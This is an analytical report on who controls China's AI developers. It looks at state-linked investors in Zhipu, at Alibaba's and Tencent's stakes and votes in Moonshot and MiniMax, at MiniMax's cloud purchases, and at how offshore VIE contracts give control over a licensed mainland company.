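Shareholders also authorised the board on 22 June 2026 to issue up to 89.2 million new shares, a fifth of the existing total, without further shareholder approval. The July sale used 19.8 million of these. If the board issued the rest, the founders' group's stake would fall to about 24.9%. If all nine directors voted, the group's three would need the support of at least two others to approve or block an issue.

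### Which investors belong to the state?

Many of Zhipu's investors are funds that mix public and private money, so the total depends on the rule for counting them. The next table includes a shareholder if a Chinese government body controls its manager or supplied more than half of its money. Eleven investors qualify. The sums are what they paid Zhipu for new shares, and the percentages are their stakes after the July sale.

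| Investor | Government behind it | When it invested | Million yuan | Stake | Manager |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin | December 2024 | 950 | 3.37% | private |
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | December 2024 | 500 | 1.77% | state |
| Zhuhai Huafa | Zhuhai | January–May 2025 | 500 | 1.77% | state |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong, Shanghai | May 2025 | 500 | 1.77% | private |
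| Dachen Chuanghong | Hunan province | several rounds to August 2024 | 106 | 1.77% | state |
| Beijing AI fund | Beijing | November 2024 and May 2025 | 400 | 1.71% | state, with a private partner |
| Social Security Zhongguancun fund | National Social Security Fund | August 2024–May 2025 | 229 | 1.44% | private |
| Hangzhou Chengtou | Hangzhou | by May 2025 | 350 | 1.24% | state |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | December 2024 | 300 | 1.06% | state |
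| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu High-tech Zone | by May 2025 | 300 | 1.06% | state |
| Junlian Jinfan | Xiamen | November 2024 | 50 | 0.38% | private |
| **Total** | | | **4,185** | **17.4%** | |

These investors paid 4.19 billion yuan, almost exactly half of everything Zhipu raised before its listing. They owned only 20% of the company just before the listing because most of them invested late, at a high price. They put about 3.65 billion yuan into the last private round, between December 2024 and May 2025, which was 83% of the money raised in that round. Private venture firms and internet companies had taken most of the risk in earlier rounds.

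The true total is probably a little higher. Shen reported in *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders* that a fund controlled by Shenzhen's city government had also bought a stake. This was probably a Shenzhen fund that paid 60 million yuan in November 2024. Adding that fund, one from Hangzhou's Shangcheng district and one linked to a state telecoms-equipment group brings the total to 18.4%. This excludes a Saudi Aramco fund with about 1.1%, since its owner is a foreign state, and a venture fund that got 30% of its money from the city of Kunshan.

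State bodies may have bought more shares at the listing. Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying a fixed amount before a public offering, put in over HK$2.98 billion of the roughly HK$4.35 billion raised, according to the law firm Linklaters. Even if all eleven were state-owned and had kept all their shares, which is very unlikely, they would add only 5.5 percentage points to the state's stake.

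### Who votes the state's shares?

Governments control the managers of seven of the eleven state-linked investors, and those seven have 10.4% of the votes, though the Beijing AI fund, which has 1.7%, also has a second general partner under the private venture firm Qiming. Private managers vote the other four investors' 7.0%. The largest of the eleven, Haihe Fuxin Youda, is in this privately managed group. Two companies owned by Tianjin's Wuqing district supplied two-thirds of its money, but a firm controlled by an investor called Wei Lidong manages it. Legend Capital manages two others, the social security fund and the Xiamen fund, so the state supplied most of the money behind nearly a third of Legend's 5.8%.

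The partnership structure that keeps DeepSeek's investors from voting therefore also limits some governments' influence at Zhipu, but at Zhipu the manager is a professional investor with no obligation to back the founders. A private fund manager also has good reason to listen to a local government from which it hopes to raise more money.

No single state-linked investor could outvote the founders. The governments behind these funds are cities, districts and a province, which compete with one another for AI companies. The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm* describes Zhuhai's investment as part of that competition. Even if all eleven investors voted together, they would need support from other shareholders to defeat the founders' 28.6%.

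They do have ordinary shareholder rights, which depend on the size of their stakes. Under China's Company Law, a shareholder with 1% of a joint stock company can put a proposal to a shareholders' meeting, and ten of the eleven qualify on their own. The seven funds with state managers together hold just over the 10% needed to demand an extra meeting. Only the Tianjin fund holds more than the 3% normally needed to inspect the accounting books. These modest rights are still more than almost any of DeepSeek's investors have.

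### Did Shanghai pay its billion yuan?

Press reports on Zhipu's fundraising tend to give larger sums than its filings do. In July 2025 two state-owned companies in Shanghai, Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group, announced an investment of 1 billion yuan. *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (Liu and Jia, 2025) described the investment as secured, but TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms* noted that only the first tranche was complete.

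That tranche is almost certainly the 500 million yuan from the fund Zhihui Linghang. Investment companies under Pudong's state-assets regulator, including one owned by Zhangjiang Group, supplied 99.8% of the fund's money. The fund received its Zhipu shares in May, more than a month before the announcement. No other Pudong fund appears among Zhipu's shareholders at its listing, so Shanghai apparently had not bought shares with the other 500 million yuan by then. It may have bought shares later, spent the money on joint projects or never paid it.

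The missing half also explains a discrepancy in the annual total. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) counted the Shanghai deal as Zhipu's fifth of the year and put the five at 3 billion yuan, but the investments Zhipu completed in 2025 came to about 2.46 billion. Adding the missing 500 million would bring this to 2.96 billion.

Hangzhou also invested less than the headline figure suggests. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures Over US$ 138 Million in Strategic Funding* reported a deal of more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 and named two Hangzhou investors, Hangzhou Urban Investment Industrial Fund and Shangcheng Capital. The two Hangzhou funds on Zhipu's shareholder list paid 450 million yuan in total. Caixin Global (2025) accurately reported that Zhuhai's Huafa Group had contributed 500 million yuan. Zhipu's filings show the same amount in two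 convertible notes, loans that later turned into shares.

### The rights that ended at listing

Before the listing, Zhipu's investors had much more power than their votes suggest. State and private investors alike had the usual protections of a venture deal, including:

- the right to nominate directors
- the right to information about the company
- first claim on its assets if it closed or was sold
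- protection against dilution if it later sold shares more cheaply
- the right to make it buy their shares back

They also approved the group's annual budget, which gave them influence over how Zhipu spent their money. The buy-back rights mattered most if Zhipu did badly. Zhipu had to book the shares with these rights as a debt that grew over time, which added 469 million yuan to its 2024 loss. Zhipu was losing almost 3 billion yuan a year, so it could not easily have repaid its investors if they had all asked for their money back at once.

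On 27 June 2025 the shareholders signed an agreement to give up these rights. The buy-back rights ended just before Zhipu first applied to list in Hong Kong, and would have revived if the company had withdrawn the application, been turned down or failed to list within 12 months. The other rights expired immediately before trading began. Hong Kong's exchange normally requires this so that no investors have privileges that public shareholders lack. After the listing, state-linked investors therefore held ordinary shares, without the extra powers of a golden share.

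A director can stay on the board after the right to nominate that person has ended. In July 2026, six of the nine directors were from outside the founders' group. Three of the six were independent, Zhang Xiaohan was an executive with a small interest in Huihui, and Li Jiaqing was nominated by Legend Capital. Only the sixth, Wang Meng, could be a state investor's nominee. So at most one board seat came with the state's 4.19 billion yuan, unless a government has an understanding with Legend about Li Jiaqing's seat.

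### What did the cities want?

Besides a return on their money, local governments usually want jobs, tax revenue and a well-known company in the district. Government funds in China have often required the companies they back to invest locally. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up investment funds to attract companies, and encouraged existing funds to reduce or drop their local-investment quotas.

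At least two of Zhipu's investors seem to have set such conditions. In September 2024 Zhipu created a Beijing subsidiary with registered capital of 300 million yuan, the same amount that Beijing's Daxing district invested in December. In October it created a Tianjin subsidiary with registered capital of 950 million yuan, the same amount as the Tianjin fund's investment, which it completed in December. Two matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so Zhipu probably agreed to put each investor's money into a local company. Registered capital is only a promise to pay in, so these figures don't show how much Zhipu spent in either place.

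Zhipu also has subsidiaries named after Shanghai, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, all places whose governments invested in it. This is weaker evidence, because Zhipu has others in Nanjing and Shenzhen, and selling to businesses across China requires local offices anyway. But as part of the Shanghai deal, according to TMTPost, Zhipu and its new investors agreed to work together on AI infrastructure in the city.

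Beijing's benefit was partly prestige. In *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing*, the Beijing Municipal Government (2026) presented the Hong Kong listing as evidence that the city was at the forefront of the global race in large models. State money has also gone into a venture fund that Zhipu set up. Jiang, in *Zhipu, one of China's 'AI Tigers', raises US$210 million*, reported that the fund raised 1.5 billion yuan from Zhipu and a mix of state-backed and private investors, including an investment unit of Beijing's Shijingshan district. The fund was meant to back young companies that could strengthen Zhipu's business, so local officials helped pay for Zhipu's expansion without getting any shares in Zhipu itself.

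The financial return has been large on paper. Investors in the last private round paid about 60.5 yuan a share, adjusted for a later share split. The July 2026 buyers paid HK$1,588, more than twenty times as much. At that price, the eleven state-linked investors' shares were worth about HK$128 billion.

Zhipu also needs its state investors less than it did. Its July share sale raised HK$31.4 billion, over six times what they had paid in total. Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the bank handling the sale, called it the first follow-on share offering by a standalone language-model company. Zhipu sold the shares to at least six professional investors and did not name them, so some of the money may also have come from the state. But Zhipu has little reason to accept a district government's conditions for a few hundred million yuan when it can raise this much in a single sale.

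### The state as a customer

A government can also influence a company by buying from it. In 2022, a Beijing government agency that drafts the city's technology policy provided 11.4% of Zhipu's revenue. In 2024, a public university in Shenzhen and a research arm of a state telecoms operator together provided 14.5%. A telecoms operator's branch in the Ningxia region provided roughly 10% in the first half of 2025. State customers may have provided more in each period, because Zhipu described only its five largest customers.

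More recent accounts don't separate state customers from private ones. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025, 73.7% of it from installing models on customers' own computers. Public bodies often want this to keep their data in-house, but many private companies do too, so this share can't be used to estimate sales to the state.

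Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than four times its revenue. Losing one large public customer would have hurt it much less than failing to raise the next funding round, so until the listing the state probably had more leverage through its investments than through its purchases. The balance may be shifting now that Zhipu can raise money on the stock market. Revenue from its cloud business, which sells online access to its models, also rose almost fourfold in 2025.

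### The Shanghai listing

Zhipu also plans to list in Shanghai. In early July 2026, press reports claimed that it had withdrawn the filing for its pre-listing guidance, or "tutoring". Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026), dated 7 July, called the reports inaccurate. Shareholders had approved the listing on 22 June, and the tutoring was complete. The listing still needs approval from the exchange and registration with the securities regulator.

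A Shanghai listing would matter a great deal to the state-linked investors because about 58% of their shares are unlisted mainland shares, which they did not convert into H shares before the Hong Kong listing. They could sell these shares on the mainland market once the lock-up following a Shanghai listing ended. They could also ask to convert them into H shares, but that would require a separate regulatory filing.

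The founders would have to settle who controls Zhipu. Under mainland takeover rules, anyone who directs more than 30% of a listed company's votes has control. Others can also show control through other evidence, such as the power to choose most of the directors or to strongly influence shareholders' decisions. With 28.6%, the group would have to rely on such evidence or say that Zhipu has no actual controller. New shares would make its case harder by diluting its stake, which would fall to about 25.7% if Zhipu sold shares equal to 10% of its enlarged capital.

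The state-linked investors can sell their H shares, which make up the other 42% of their holdings, from 8 January 2027. Mainland law bars everyone who owned shares before the Hong Kong listing from selling them for a year after it, so these investors cannot have reduced their holdings through sales since the listing. Most of the founders' shares are unlisted, so Liu would keep nearly all of his votes even if the partnerships he manages sold all their H shares.

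## How much say do Alibaba and Tencent have in Moonshot and MiniMax?

Alibaba and Tencent have very little say in MiniMax as shareholders. Alibaba owns 11.4% of the company but casts only 3.7% of the votes, Tencent probably casts less than 1%, and the founder, Yan Junjie, casts 69%. Moonshot is harder to judge because it has not yet published its shareholders' stakes or special rights. Alibaba bought about 36% of Moonshot in the year to March 2024, and that stake has probably shrunk to between 16% and 24% unless Alibaba kept buying. Alibaba has more influence over MiniMax as a computing supplier than as a shareholder, and the same may be true at Moonshot.

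### Alibaba's 36% of Moonshot

Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists Moonshot among the group's significant strategic investments. Alibaba invested a total of about $0.8 billion in preferred shares, for about 36% of the company. Preferred shareholders usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company closes or is sold. In venture deals, they often also negotiate vetoes and a board seat.

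The price Alibaba paid doesn't quite match press reports. According to The Next Web (2026), Moonshot raised $1 billion in February 2024 in a round led by Alibaba, at a valuation of $2.5 billion including the new money. At that valuation, $0.8 billion would have bought only 32% of Moonshot. Alibaba reported the $0.8 billion as a total, so it may have bought some of its shares separately at a lower price.

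Changing a Cayman company's constitution normally takes two-thirds of the votes, so a 36% stake would have been enough to block a change if every share had one vote. But Moonshot may have given its founders extra votes. MiniMax did so in July 2023, giving its founders ten votes a share when they still owned about half of the company.

### Paying for shares with computing

Press reports in 2024 claimed that Alibaba paid for part of its Moonshot stake with credits for its cloud service. Alibaba's description of the deal gives only the total, so the split between cash and credits is uncertain.

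Suppose a cloud company buys 10% of a start-up for $100 million, with $60 million in cash and $40 million in credits. The start-up issues the same number of shares as it would for $100 million in cash, but it can spend the $40 million only with its new shareholder. If the cloud company spends $25 million to provide that computing, the stake costs it $85 million. It may also be able to report revenue as the start-up uses the credits.

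Credits carry no votes, but they discourage the start-up from moving to another cloud until it has used them up. This matters most when the start-up is short of cash. Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026) cites an internal letter in which Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said the company had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in the bank by the end of 2025. Moonshot can now afford to buy computing elsewhere, if it can find enough, however much Alibaba paid in credits in 2024.

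### How far has Alibaba's stake shrunk?

Moonshot has raised money at least five times since the Alibaba deal. The next table estimates what would be left of Alibaba's 36% stake if it had not bought or sold shares after March 2024.

| Round | New money | Valuation | Alibaba's remaining stake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Later in 2024 | unknown | $3bn | 30–36% |
| December 2025 | $0.5bn | about $4.3bn | 27–32% |
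| January–April 2026 | about $1.4bn | $4.3bn–18bn | 20–30% |
| May 2026 | $2bn | $20bn | 18–27% |
| July 2026 | $3.5bn | $35bn | 16–24% |

The ranges are wide mainly because the price of the early 2026 rounds is uncertain. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* cites a total of $3.9 billion raised between November 2025 and May 2026. Subtracting the December and May rounds leaves $1.4 billion for the early 2026 rounds. That would have bought about a quarter of the company at December's price but only 8% at May's. The December valuation is also an estimate. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) described a price of $30 billion in June as a sevenfold increase, which implies about $4.3 billion six months earlier.

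The July figures come from *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Moonshot originally hoped to raise $1–2 billion in that round.

Alibaba may own more than the table suggests, because The Next Web names it among the investors in the recent rounds. To keep a 36% stake from December 2025 to July 2026, it would have had to put in about $2.7 billion, more than three times its original investment. It could afford that, but new investors also wanted shares. New staff shares and any further rounds would have reduced its stake a little. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) reported another round in August, which was still open in early September.

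Even 16% of Moonshot was worth about $5.6 billion at July's price, seven times what Alibaba paid for its original 36%.

### What do Tencent and Yang own?

Tencent is one of Moonshot's investors, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), but the size of its stake is not public. The Next Web reported its participation in the recent rounds as a rumour that Moonshot had not confirmed. If Tencent did join those rounds, its money did not buy much of the company. The investment arm of the delivery company Meituan paid more than $200 million for just over 1% in May, and by July each 1% cost $350 million.

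Yang's stake is not public either, but the funding rounds imply a rough upper limit. Moonshot sold about 40% of itself in February 2024, leaving about 60% with existing shareholders, including Yang, his co-founders, staff and earlier investors. Later rounds would have reduced their combined stake to between 27% and 41% by July 2026. Yang therefore owns well under half of Moonshot, unless the company has since given him a very large block of new shares.

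If Yang controls most of the votes, he must do so through shares with extra votes, voting agreements or control of other people's shares. He could keep some of these arrangements as the group moves its investors into the mainland company. China's Company Law lets a joint stock company create shares with extra votes before it sells shares to the public.

### Can Moonshot's investors veto a listing?

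Moonshot's board seats and investor vetoes remain private, but its plans to go public offer a little evidence of how much say its investors have. In his December letter, Yang told staff that Moonshot was in no hurry to list. By July 2026, however, the company had sent its investors a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). People familiar with the matter said Moonshot judged the time was right after its annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June.

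According to that account, the company chose the timing and then asked its investors to agree. That request is weak evidence that Alibaba has a veto, because companies generally need their shareholders' approval to list. It is unclear from the resolution whether a simple majority was enough or whether the preferred shareholders had to approve it separately. If they did, Alibaba would have had considerable bargaining power as the largest known buyer of preferred shares, but little reason to use that power, since a listing would let it sell shares that had risen enormously in value.

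Moonshot's Hong Kong listing could raise $3 billion, China Money Network reported in September. A week later, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) linked the company's plans to also list in Shanghai to its need for cash and a queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. Either listing would require a prospectus disclosing the main shareholders and how they vote. Hong Kong would also normally require the investors' special rights to end, as it did at Zhipu, so Alibaba's legal power over Moonshot is probably greatest before the listing.

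### The investors who challenged Yang

The best-known legal challenge to Yang came from investors in his previous company, Recurrent AI. In November 2024, five of its seven investors started arbitration at the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre against Yang and Zhang Yutao, Moonshot's co-founder and chief technology officer. TechNode's *Moonshot AI $3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024) names the five as GSR Ventures, Jingya Capital, Boyu Capital, Huashan Capital and Wanyu Capital. They alleged that the two men had started Moonshot and raised money for it without first getting waivers from Recurrent's investors.

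GSR's managing partner, Zhu Xiaohu, argued that Moonshot had begun as a project inside Recurrent, which had developed it for more than two years (Sun, 2024, *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off*). If so, Recurrent's investors had paid for some of the early work and might deserve a share of the result. The founders' lawyers replied that the claim had no basis in law or fact.

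Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* lists Recurrent as a claimant alongside the five investors, while TechNode named only the investors. The difference could matter a lot, because investors can complain that the founders ignored their right to consent, but Recurrent could also claim that Moonshot had taken its technology.

By late February 2025 both sides had paid their fees and the tribunal was in place, according to TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025). Yang had offered to give up some shares, but fewer than the investors wanted. The offer shows that investors with no apparent votes in Moonshot could still pressure him to give up part of his stake. He need not have expected to lose, since a founder might give up shares to remove an obstacle to raising money.

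Neither side has announced an outcome. Hong Kong arbitration is normally confidential, so the parties may have settled or received a decision without making it public. A prospectus would have to disclose the dispute if it still threatened Yang's shares or the company's technology.

The investors' arbitration case against Yang rested on promises they believed he had made at his earlier company. Arbitrators get their authority from an agreement between the parties, so they could order Yang to pay damages or perhaps hand over shares, but they could not vote him off Moonshot's board. The case therefore threatened Yang's wealth more than his job, unless he needed the disputed shares to keep control. It did not stop later investors from putting more than $7 billion into Moonshot.

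### Counting the votes at MiniMax

The next table shows shareholders' votes, calculated from MiniMax's filings using the share count of 21 August 2026. It assumes that Tencent and miHoYo, the games company behind *Genshin Impact*, still had the shares they held just before MiniMax listed in January, though either could have bought or sold shares since.

| Shareholder | Shares (million) | Share of company | Votes on most matters |
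|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yan Junjie | 79.1 | 22.7% | 69.1% |
| Yun Yeyi, co-founder and president | 7.0 | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Alibaba | 39.7 | 11.4% | 3.7% |
| miHoYo | 17.9 | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Tencent | 7.2 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Everyone else | 198.3 | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| **Total** | **349.2** | **100%** | **100%** |

Yan owns about twice as much of MiniMax as Alibaba does but has nearly 19 times as many votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Those shares let him decide most shareholder votes even if everyone else votes against him.

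Alibaba, miHoYo, the venture firm IDG and Tencent together had about a quarter of MiniMax's shares before the listing and under 7% of the votes. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* wrongly called them the controlling shareholders. MiniMax had put forward exactly these four as "sophisticated independent investors", a Hong Kong category for experienced outside backers of technology companies, and the article probably confused the two terms.

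Alibaba's stake in MiniMax fell from 15.7% in mid-2024 to 13.7% just before the listing. Taibo reported that Alibaba bought $30 million of shares in the offering, which is consistent with the 1.41 million shares added to its holding. Alibaba owned 12.6% after the offering, and its stake fell to 11.4% when MiniMax sold new shares in July.

New shares dilute Yan's votes much more slowly than his economic stake. In July MiniMax also sold HK$6.5 billion of bonds that holders can convert into 19.4 million new shares, and in August it asked shareholders to let it issue another 69.8 million. If it issued all these shares, Yan would own 18% of MiniMax and cast 64% of the votes. He would keep a majority until the company had issued about 413 million new one-vote shares, which is more than the total number it has now.

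Alibaba has more influence over the five kinds of decision for which every share has one vote, such as changing the constitution or appointing independent directors. Hong Kong normally requires three-quarters of the votes cast to change a listed company's constitution, so Alibaba could block a change alone if fewer than about 45% of the shares voted. Together with miHoYo and Tencent, it could block one at any turnout below about 74%, but the three could not force a change through.

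### The rights that MiniMax's investors gave up

Before MiniMax listed, its investors had special rights much like those of Zhipu's investors, including rights to appoint directors and to make the company buy back their shares. They could also buy new shares and sell alongside other shareholders. Under an agreement of 23 June 2025, the buy-back rights stopped just before MiniMax first applied to list, and all the special rights ended when trading began on 9 January 2026.

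Two of the nine directors still have links to the investors: Chen Yingjie, who runs strategic investment at Alibaba, and Liu Wei, who co-founded miHoYo. The other seven are four executives, including Yan and Yun, and three independent directors. No Tencent executive appears to be on the board. The right to appoint directors has ended, and shareholders of a Hong Kong-listed company can remove a director by a simple majority, so Chen and Liu can now stay only as long as Yan wants them to.

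Chen's board seat could still be more useful to Alibaba than its 3.7% of the votes, particularly since Alibaba develops competing models. But as a director he has to act in MiniMax's interest, and he cannot simply pass its confidential plans to Alibaba.

MiniMax says Alibaba plays no part in its daily operations or management. Nothing in its filings contradicts this, but the company wanted Hong Kong's exchange to accept Alibaba as an independent investor, which gave it a reason to emphasise the point.

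### Two votes in September

MiniMax called a shareholders' meeting for 15 September 2026 to decide how much computing it could buy from Alibaba and how many new shares it could issue. The MiniMax circular set different voting rules for the two decisions.

Hong Kong's rules barred Alibaba from using its shares to vote on its own cloud contract with MiniMax. The trustee of the staff share plan also abstained, so Yan had about 73% of the remaining votes and could decide the matter without small investors.

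The rules barred Yan, as the controlling shareholder, from voting in favour of the new shares. This raised Alibaba's share of the available votes to about 12.7%, more than three times its normal level. But Yan's co-founder Yun, a MiniMax executive whose shares carry ten votes each, could still vote in favour and had about 22%, more than Alibaba.

### Does MiniMax depend on Alibaba's computers?

MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba's cloud business grew from $3.1 million in 2023 to $10 million in 2024 and $75.9 million in 2025. It spent almost as much in the first half of 2026 alone, when its revenue was $116.6 million, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Those purchases equaled about 65% of its revenue for the half-year.

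In August the two companies agreed to raise the annual limits on these purchases, subject to shareholders' approval:

| Year | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2026 | $115m | $300m |
| 2027 | $125m | $400m |
| 2028 | $135m | $500m |

The new limits allow MiniMax to spend up to $1.2 billion on Alibaba's cloud services over three years, though it does not have to spend that much. Alibaba's stake in MiniMax was worth about $1.36 billion at the July share sale price, so the cloud business could matter nearly as much to Alibaba as the shares.

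For now, Alibaba isn't an important sales channel for MiniMax. It paid about $500,000 for access to MiniMax's models in the first half of 2026, less than 1% of what MiniMax paid Alibaba. The two companies expect these payments to grow quickly as Alibaba adds MiniMax's speech and text models to its products, and the limit for 2028 is $33 million.

A supplier on this scale could do real damage by raising prices, reserving scarce chips for its own models or cutting off service. MiniMax has warned investors that a cloud provider could restrict or end its access, which could interrupt its services while it looked for a replacement. But MiniMax has other options. Its purchases from Alibaba equalled 30% of its research and development spending in 2025, and its financial adviser assumed the same proportion for the money it raised in July. MiniMax's staff must compare Alibaba's prices with those of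 at least two other providers before starting a new transaction.

MiniMax began using Alibaba's cloud before Alibaba invested in it. The investment may have increased that use, but MiniMax's computing needs were growing rapidly anyway. Alibaba could slow MiniMax down or raise its costs, but it probably could not dictate what MiniMax builds.

Moonshot has more alternatives for selling its models. China Money Network reported that Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host Kimi. Moonshot also released the weights of its K3 model (the numbers the model learned in training), so other companies can download and run it. Alibaba doesn't need a large stake in Moonshot to offer K3 to its own cloud customers. Computing power is the greater constraint, because demand for K3 has strained Moonshot's capacity. If Alibaba has spare chips when other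 suppliers don't, it has some power over Moonshot regardless of how many shareholder votes it has.

### Buyers and rivals

Alibaba or Tencent could try to buy one of the developers outright, but at MiniMax, Yan's ten-vote shares become one-vote shares if he sells them. If Alibaba bought all of Yan's shares, it would own 34% of MiniMax but cast only about 29% of the votes, and Yun would still have 17%. Alibaba would need to buy many more shares from other investors to get a majority, and Yan can refuse to sell. At Moonshot, a buyer would need to know who holds the votes and vetoes, and the price rose from about $4 billion to $35 billion in seven months.

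Alibaba and Tencent have their own models, Qwen and Hunyuan, which compete with Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models. This gives them a reason to want influence over the smaller companies, and the founders a reason to refuse it. Tencent has invested especially widely, with stakes in Moonshot and MiniMax and about 4% of DeepSeek. It can profit if any of them succeeds, without having to manage a competitor.

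At MiniMax, Yan's ten-vote shares limit Alibaba's power far more than Tencent's stake does. Alibaba has more than five times as many shares as Tencent, and even if the two voted together, they would have only 4.3% of the votes on most matters.

Rivalry could matter more at Moonshot if the preferred shareholders vote as a group, because Tencent and the other investors might then outvote Alibaba. But if Alibaba has its own veto, those investors cannot vote to remove it. A listing on the usual Hong Kong terms would end that veto, and Alibaba's say would then depend mainly on how many shares it still holds and how many votes Yang has.

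## How can an offshore company control a Chinese developer by contract?

An offshore group that owns no shares in a mainland company can control it by signing contracts with the company and its registered owners. The contracts give the group the company's profits, the owners' votes and the right to buy the owners' shares. MiniMax ran part of its business this way until June 2025, and Moonshot was dismantling a similar structure in 2026. Zhipu and DeepSeek raise money through mainland companies that own their businesses directly.

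These contracts work well while the registered owners cooperate, but they are hard to enforce against an owner who doesn't. The main registered owner is usually the founder, so a structure that investors rely on for control can also make the founder harder to remove.

### Why not just buy the shares?

China restricts foreign ownership in some industries through a "negative list". The 2024 edition took effect on 1 November 2024, and companies applying to go public in Hong Kong were still citing it in April 2026. It caps foreign ownership at 50% for companies that provide value-added telecommunications services, a category that includes many commercial websites and apps. E-commerce, call centres and a few other services are exempt. The list also bans foreign investment in several kinds of online media, including news and publishing.

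MiniMax needed an ICP licence (a telecoms licence for internet information services) to run some of its apps and websites in China. Training a model doesn't require one. A foreign-owned company can therefore employ the researchers and own the model, but it can't wholly own the company that holds the licence. A Cayman company counts as foreign even if its founder is Chinese. It could buy half of the licensed company, but would then have a claim on only half of the profits.

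In April 2024 the industry ministry announced a pilot scheme that removes the 50% limit for some services in approved areas. The first areas were Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan, which include the home cities of Moonshot and MiniMax. The scheme covers services such as data centres, internet access and platforms that publish information. A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because China's telecoms rules treat search and interactive messaging as separate services. MiniMax moved its licences to Chinese-owned companies in 2025, more than a year after the pilot began, which suggests the pilot hadn't solved its problem.

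### From the Cayman Islands to the licensed company

李, 薛 and colleagues (2020), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe two versions of the usual offshore structure. In both, the founders and investors own a Cayman company, which raises the money and may later list its shares. The Cayman company owns a Hong Kong company, mainly to benefit from a tax arrangement between Hong Kong and the mainland. The Hong Kong company owns a mainland subsidiary.

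If foreign-ownership limits don't apply, the foreign-owned subsidiary can run the whole business. If they do, it signs contracts with a separate Chinese company, the VIE, which holds the licence. The chain of ownership ends at the subsidiary, which is connected to the VIE only by those contracts.

Not every Chinese company with a Cayman parent has a VIE, although journalists often use "red-chip" for structures with or without one. MiniMax was still a Cayman company in August 2026, but it had stopped using a VIE more than a year earlier.

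Investors in a group with a VIE buy shares in the Cayman company and own no part of the licensed one. Jinxin Technology, a Chinese company that applied to list on Nasdaq, told investors that its Cayman company had no operations of its own and warned that they might never directly own shares in its VIE. Before its Hong Kong listing, Readboy, which makes learning devices for students, disclosed that two men owned all of its licensed company and the listed group owned none.

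### What each contract secures

Kite AI is another invented company. Foreign investors own 70% of its Cayman parent, Kite Cayman, and the founder owns 30%. A foreign-owned subsidiary, Kite Research, employs the engineers and owns the models. Kite Online holds the ICP licence and sells subscriptions to Chinese users. The founder is the registered owner of 99% of Kite Online, and an employee owns the other 1%.

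Kite Research would normally sign five kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | What Kite Research gets |
|---|---|
| Exclusive services agreement | A fee that can take nearly all of Kite Online's profit |
| Purchase option | The right to buy the owners' shares, or choose who buys them, at the lowest price the law allows |
| Share pledge | The owners' shares as collateral for their promises |
| Voting proxy | The power to vote the owners' shares and appoint Kite Online's directors |
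| Spouses' consent | A promise by each owner's spouse not to claim the shares |

Suppose Kite Online collects 100 million yuan in subscriptions and has 20 million in costs of its own. Kite Research could charge it close to 80 million for technology and support, leaving almost no profit for Kite Online's registered owners. Kite Cayman could then include all of Kite Online's revenue in the group's accounts, because it directs the company and receives nearly all the benefit.

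Without the other contracts, the founder could use a 99% shareholding to appoint new directors and cancel the services agreement. The proxy prevents this by taking away the founder's votes. The pledge prevents the founder from selling the shares without Kite Research's consent, as long as the parties register it with the market regulator. If the founder leaves, the option lets Kite Research transfer the shares to someone else, who must be Chinese while the foreign-ownership limit applies. The spouses also sign, because they could acquire the shares through a divorce or death.

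To get profits out of China, the foreign-owned mainland subsidiary that receives the services fee must then pay a dividend to its parent. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that mainland companies can pay dividends only out of profits. A foreign-owned company must also set aside at least 10% of its after-tax profit each year until its reserve equals half of its registered capital.

Hong Kong's stock exchange accepts VIEs only where foreign-ownership rules make them necessary, so a company must show that its contracts are "narrowly tailored" to the restricted business. Before listing in 2018, the phone maker Xiaomi argued that its contracts met this test because its online marketplace needed an ICP licence, which one of its Chinese companies held.

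### MiniMax's contracts

MiniMax's VIE was Shanghai MiniMax, founded in January 2023. It operated some of the group's apps and its open platform, which sells access to MiniMax's models. Another company, Shanghai Jizhi, developed models. The Cayman parent owned Shanghai Jizhi through intermediate companies, and Shanghai Jizhi controlled Shanghai MiniMax by contract.

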